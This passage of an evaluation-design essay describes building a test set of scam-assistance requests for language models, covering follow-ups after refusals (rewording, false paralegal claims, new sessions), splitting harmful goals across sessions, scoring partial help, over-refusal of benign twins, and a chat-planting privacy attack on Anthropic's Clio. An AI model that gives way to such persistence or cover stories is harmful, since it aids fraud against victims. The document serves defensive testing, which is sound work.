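The reports mention no refusals in the scam cases, so the False Witness follow-ups have to come from other groups, and the researcher should mark them as borrowed. The user could repeat the request, use a milder word for the fee, ask for only the paragraph about money, claim to be a paralegal or start a new session. Each follow-up should come straight after the refusal in one set of runs and at the end of a sequence in another. That way, if the fourth message works, the researcher can tell whether the wording or the persistence mattered.

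The test should also send each follow-up to a model that hasn't refused anything. Jordan did this with nine models, asking each for its opinion about a class of institutions, either directly or after it had refused a larger version of the request. Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the direct requests and 65.8 percent of those that followed the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. On requests that the models had refused in public test sets, asking for more first didn't significantly raise any model's answer rate. The exact numbers probably don't carry over to scams, but they show that an earlier refusal can make a model more or less likely to answer the next request.

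This matters for a common way to estimate what persistence achieves. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that chance is 41 percent after five tries and 65 percent after ten.

Real tries are not independent. Suppose a model helps with 10 percent of requests because one scenario in ten always works and the other nine never do. Ten tries at the same scenario would then succeed no more often than one. Jordan found signs of this by resubmitting harmless prompts that six models had refused. Over four more tries, only 1.9 to 15 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. In such cases the formula overstates how much repetition helps. It can also understate the success of an operator who learns from each refusal, as the Malaysian election operators did when they negotiated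 milder wording.

It is better to run all ten tries and report the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Operators also risk a ban with each attempt, and a test on an ordinary research account won't capture that risk unless the company takes part.

### Checking that the requests sound real

Few people can judge whether a request sounds like a scam worker or a researcher's idea of one. The companies' investigators have read real conversations, and former scam workers, such as those Gressel and colleagues interviewed, have written some themselves. The two groups would probably make different mistakes, because investigators know only the operators they caught and a former worker may know only one compound.

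Asking reviewers specific questions is more useful than asking for a general realism score. For example, they could be asked whether someone at this stage of the scam would paste in the whole letter or only the last message, and whether that person would mention a tone at all. The reviewers could also see the harmful requests mixed with their benign twins, without labels. If they can pick out the harmful ones from the instruction alone, the writer has probably made them too sinister.

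For False Witness, a reviewer might point out that a worker with 40 open chats wouldn't explain who the client is. The researcher would then cut that explanation from the plain version. Reviewers should check the twins too, ideally with help from someone who does the honest job. A lawyer who handles fee agreements would notice details that a fraud investigator might not.

### Scoring the whole conversation

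A model can refuse most requests and still give an operator much of what they wanted, as in the Iranian malware case. The score should therefore measure how much help the operator got by the end of the conversation.

*Magnet* scores an attack by splitting the harmful goal into parts that a judge can check separately, weighting them equally, and adding up those the attacker obtained. For False Witness, the parts could be a translation of the client's message, a reply that sounds like an American lawyer, the demand for a fee in advance, and the request for proof of payment. Equal weights seem wrong here, because a polished letter without the demand brings in no money. The researcher should set the weights before running the test, so that nobody can adjust them afterward to make a model look better.

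*Magnet* counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half the parts. On average across nine models, attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when all the parts came in one message, 26 percent when they came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4 percent when they came in separate sessions. A test limited to single messages would have found half the success rate of separate sessions.

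Scoring whole conversations takes more resources than scoring single messages, and it isn't always necessary. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates for single messages and longer agent runs on AgentHarm. Across eight models, the rates differed by about six percentage points on average. Four models refused more often on single messages, and the other four refused more often in agent runs. Because AgentHarm's tasks are openly harmful, this result supports using single messages to test blunt requests but provides little evidence about translation or split tasks.

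Partial help needs its own labels. RefusalBench uses five: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Half of the 18 leading models it tested tended to hedge but still help on the most sensitive tasks, which a yes-or-no measure would have hidden. With agents, the scorer also has to check the agent's actions as well as its replies. *AgentBoundary* (2026) notes that sets such as XSTest and SORRY-Bench evaluate only replies.

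Searching for refusal phrases is a poor way to apply these labels. In Jordan's study, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, while two AI judges from other companies put it at 20.9 percent. The model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. AI judges can fail too, and *Magnet* had to remove its judge's safety filters because they blocked the material. The record should also show which safeguard acted. About half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's initial screening came from a separate classifier, not the model.

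Finally, the researcher subtracts the refusal rate for each harmful version's harmless twin from the rate for the harmful version. A model that refuses 60 percent of the letters demanding money in advance and 10 percent of the honest ones scores 0.5. One that refuses 90 and 85 percent scores 0.05, although it blocks more scams. In RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 was the best at separating sensitive tasks from ordinary ones but ranked seventh in overall refusals.

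### What a clean score can show

If the set has 75 scenarios, each in four harmful versions, and a model refuses all 300, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 percent, the model would still refuse all 300 about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

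A 1 percent chance of success per try may be too high when someone automates their requests. Someone who made 300 independent tries at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of prompts.

Even the 1 percent limit assumes independent trials. Four versions of one letter are similar, and if they always got the same response, the test would effectively contain only 75 trials and the limit would be about 4 percent. RefusalBench has a similar problem. Seven models refused all 75 of its most harmful trials, and by its own calculation their failure rate could still be almost 5 percent. But those trials were 15 prompts repeated five times, so the limit could be higher.

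Adding requests to the test set helps more than repeating the same ones. When Jordan used 60 requests to estimate an effect on Opus 5, running each one ten times instead of once reduced the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. With ten runs of each request, increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60 reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7 points. However large the test set is, the margin of error applies only to requests like those in it.

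Using the set to test a detector that looks for misuse in ordinary traffic raises a different problem. If misuse is rare, most of the detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 95 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

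The same detector would look excellent on a test set that was half harmful, because 99 percent of its alarms would be correct. The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since no company publishes the real one. Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, which doesn't depend on how common misuse is. But they allow a rate of up to 10 percent, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the example above, so a company with that much traffic would need a far lower limit.

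### Keeping part of the set private

If the whole set is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident. One solution is to publish some scenarios as examples and keep the rest for testing. Weidener and colleagues withheld their 15 most harmful prompts but published a hash of each one, which is a code computed from the prompt's text. Altering even a comma changes the hash, so someone who later gets access to the prompts can confirm that they are the originals.

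The benign twins can mostly be public, although a developer could train on those too. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and private parts would suggest that the model had been trained on the public part.

The set also needs new scenarios as reports appear, but a fixed core should stay so that this year's models can be compared with last year's. Each scenario should list the date of its source and the model involved, because a trick that worked on a 2024 model may be useless now. New scenarios should be checked for duplicates of old ones, because companies sometimes rename the groups they report on.

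### What can still go wrong

A test set built from published cases has the same biases as those cases, and weighting the final score by the number of cases in each harm area would repeat them. Reporting separate results for each harm area and request style, with no overall score, is safer.

Invented wording is a bigger problem. For False Witness, the researcher has to supply almost every word of the request apart from "American English." Several people, including speakers of the operators' languages, should therefore write each scenario independently. If a model helps with one writer's version and refuses another's, the report's paraphrase isn't detailed enough to show how the model would treat the real operator. The results should show this variation rather than only an average.

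Models may also recognize a test. A letter with round sums, an obviously fake address and no spelling mistakes doesn't look like one from a busy scam center. A model that detects the test might refuse more often than it would in real use, or help because a test won't hurt anybody. More convincing details reduce the problem but make the material more useful to a scammer.

The set could also help imitators if it listed exact wordings and how often each one worked on each model, because a newcomer could learn which model to use and what to type. Repeating that scammers ask for translations reveals little, since the reports already say so. The researcher could publish the coding scheme, the scoring rules and the twins, give the successful harmful versions to the companies, and release only broad results. Even a finding that cover stories work better than plain requests would help some attackers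 a little, but defenders need it too, and many attackers have already worked it out.

### Using the companies' own data

Companies could avoid much of the guesswork by sharing summaries of real conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic produces such summaries for its own research. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Researchers see only the descriptions and the size of each group.

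Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. It uncovered a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. False Witness presents a similar problem, since it involves a harmless task applied to harmful pasted text.

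To build a test set, a company could use the same method to count how often banned scammers give a reason for their requests. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends and isn't useful for rare behavior. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorized staff trace results to accounts. This makes the version best suited to studying misuse the hardest to share.

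Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a first attempt to let outsiders use the tool now called Anthropic Insights. Three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic shared most categories that described misuse but withheld those showing how users got around its safeguards. The redactions affected less than 5 percent of categories in each study, but they covered what someone scripting follow-ups to a refusal would want to know. It makes sense to withhold these details from a public release, but withholding them from an evaluator who had agreed to keep them confidential would be harder to justify.

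The tool's results also depend on how researchers phrase their questions. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, and some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Nobody could check those categories against the conversations.

Privacy is also a concern, especially because scam conversations contain victims' messages. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats designed to be grouped with a target's chat and make the group's summary reveal the target's details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65 percent of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such planting possible but impractical, since an attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen. A team at Imperial College London spent two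 weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider attacks by a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knew about the study and planted chats.

A company could instead let outside evaluators run real misuse cases on its new models, inside its own systems. The wording would be authentic, including spelling mistakes and pasted messages. But a recorded conversation stops making sense once the new model answers differently from the old one. If the old model refused and the new one complies, the operator's next message is an argument against a refusal that never happened. Someone would still have to write new follow-ups, and the company would still choose the cases. Results also couldn't be compared between companies, because each would use its own cases, whereas anyone can run a public set on every model.

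The two approaches work better together. A company could run the public scenarios alongside its real cases and publish only the refusal rate for each set. If a model refused 40 percent of the invented scam requests and 5 percent of the real ones, outsiders would learn that the invented wording was too obvious, without the company having to reveal any of the real prompts.
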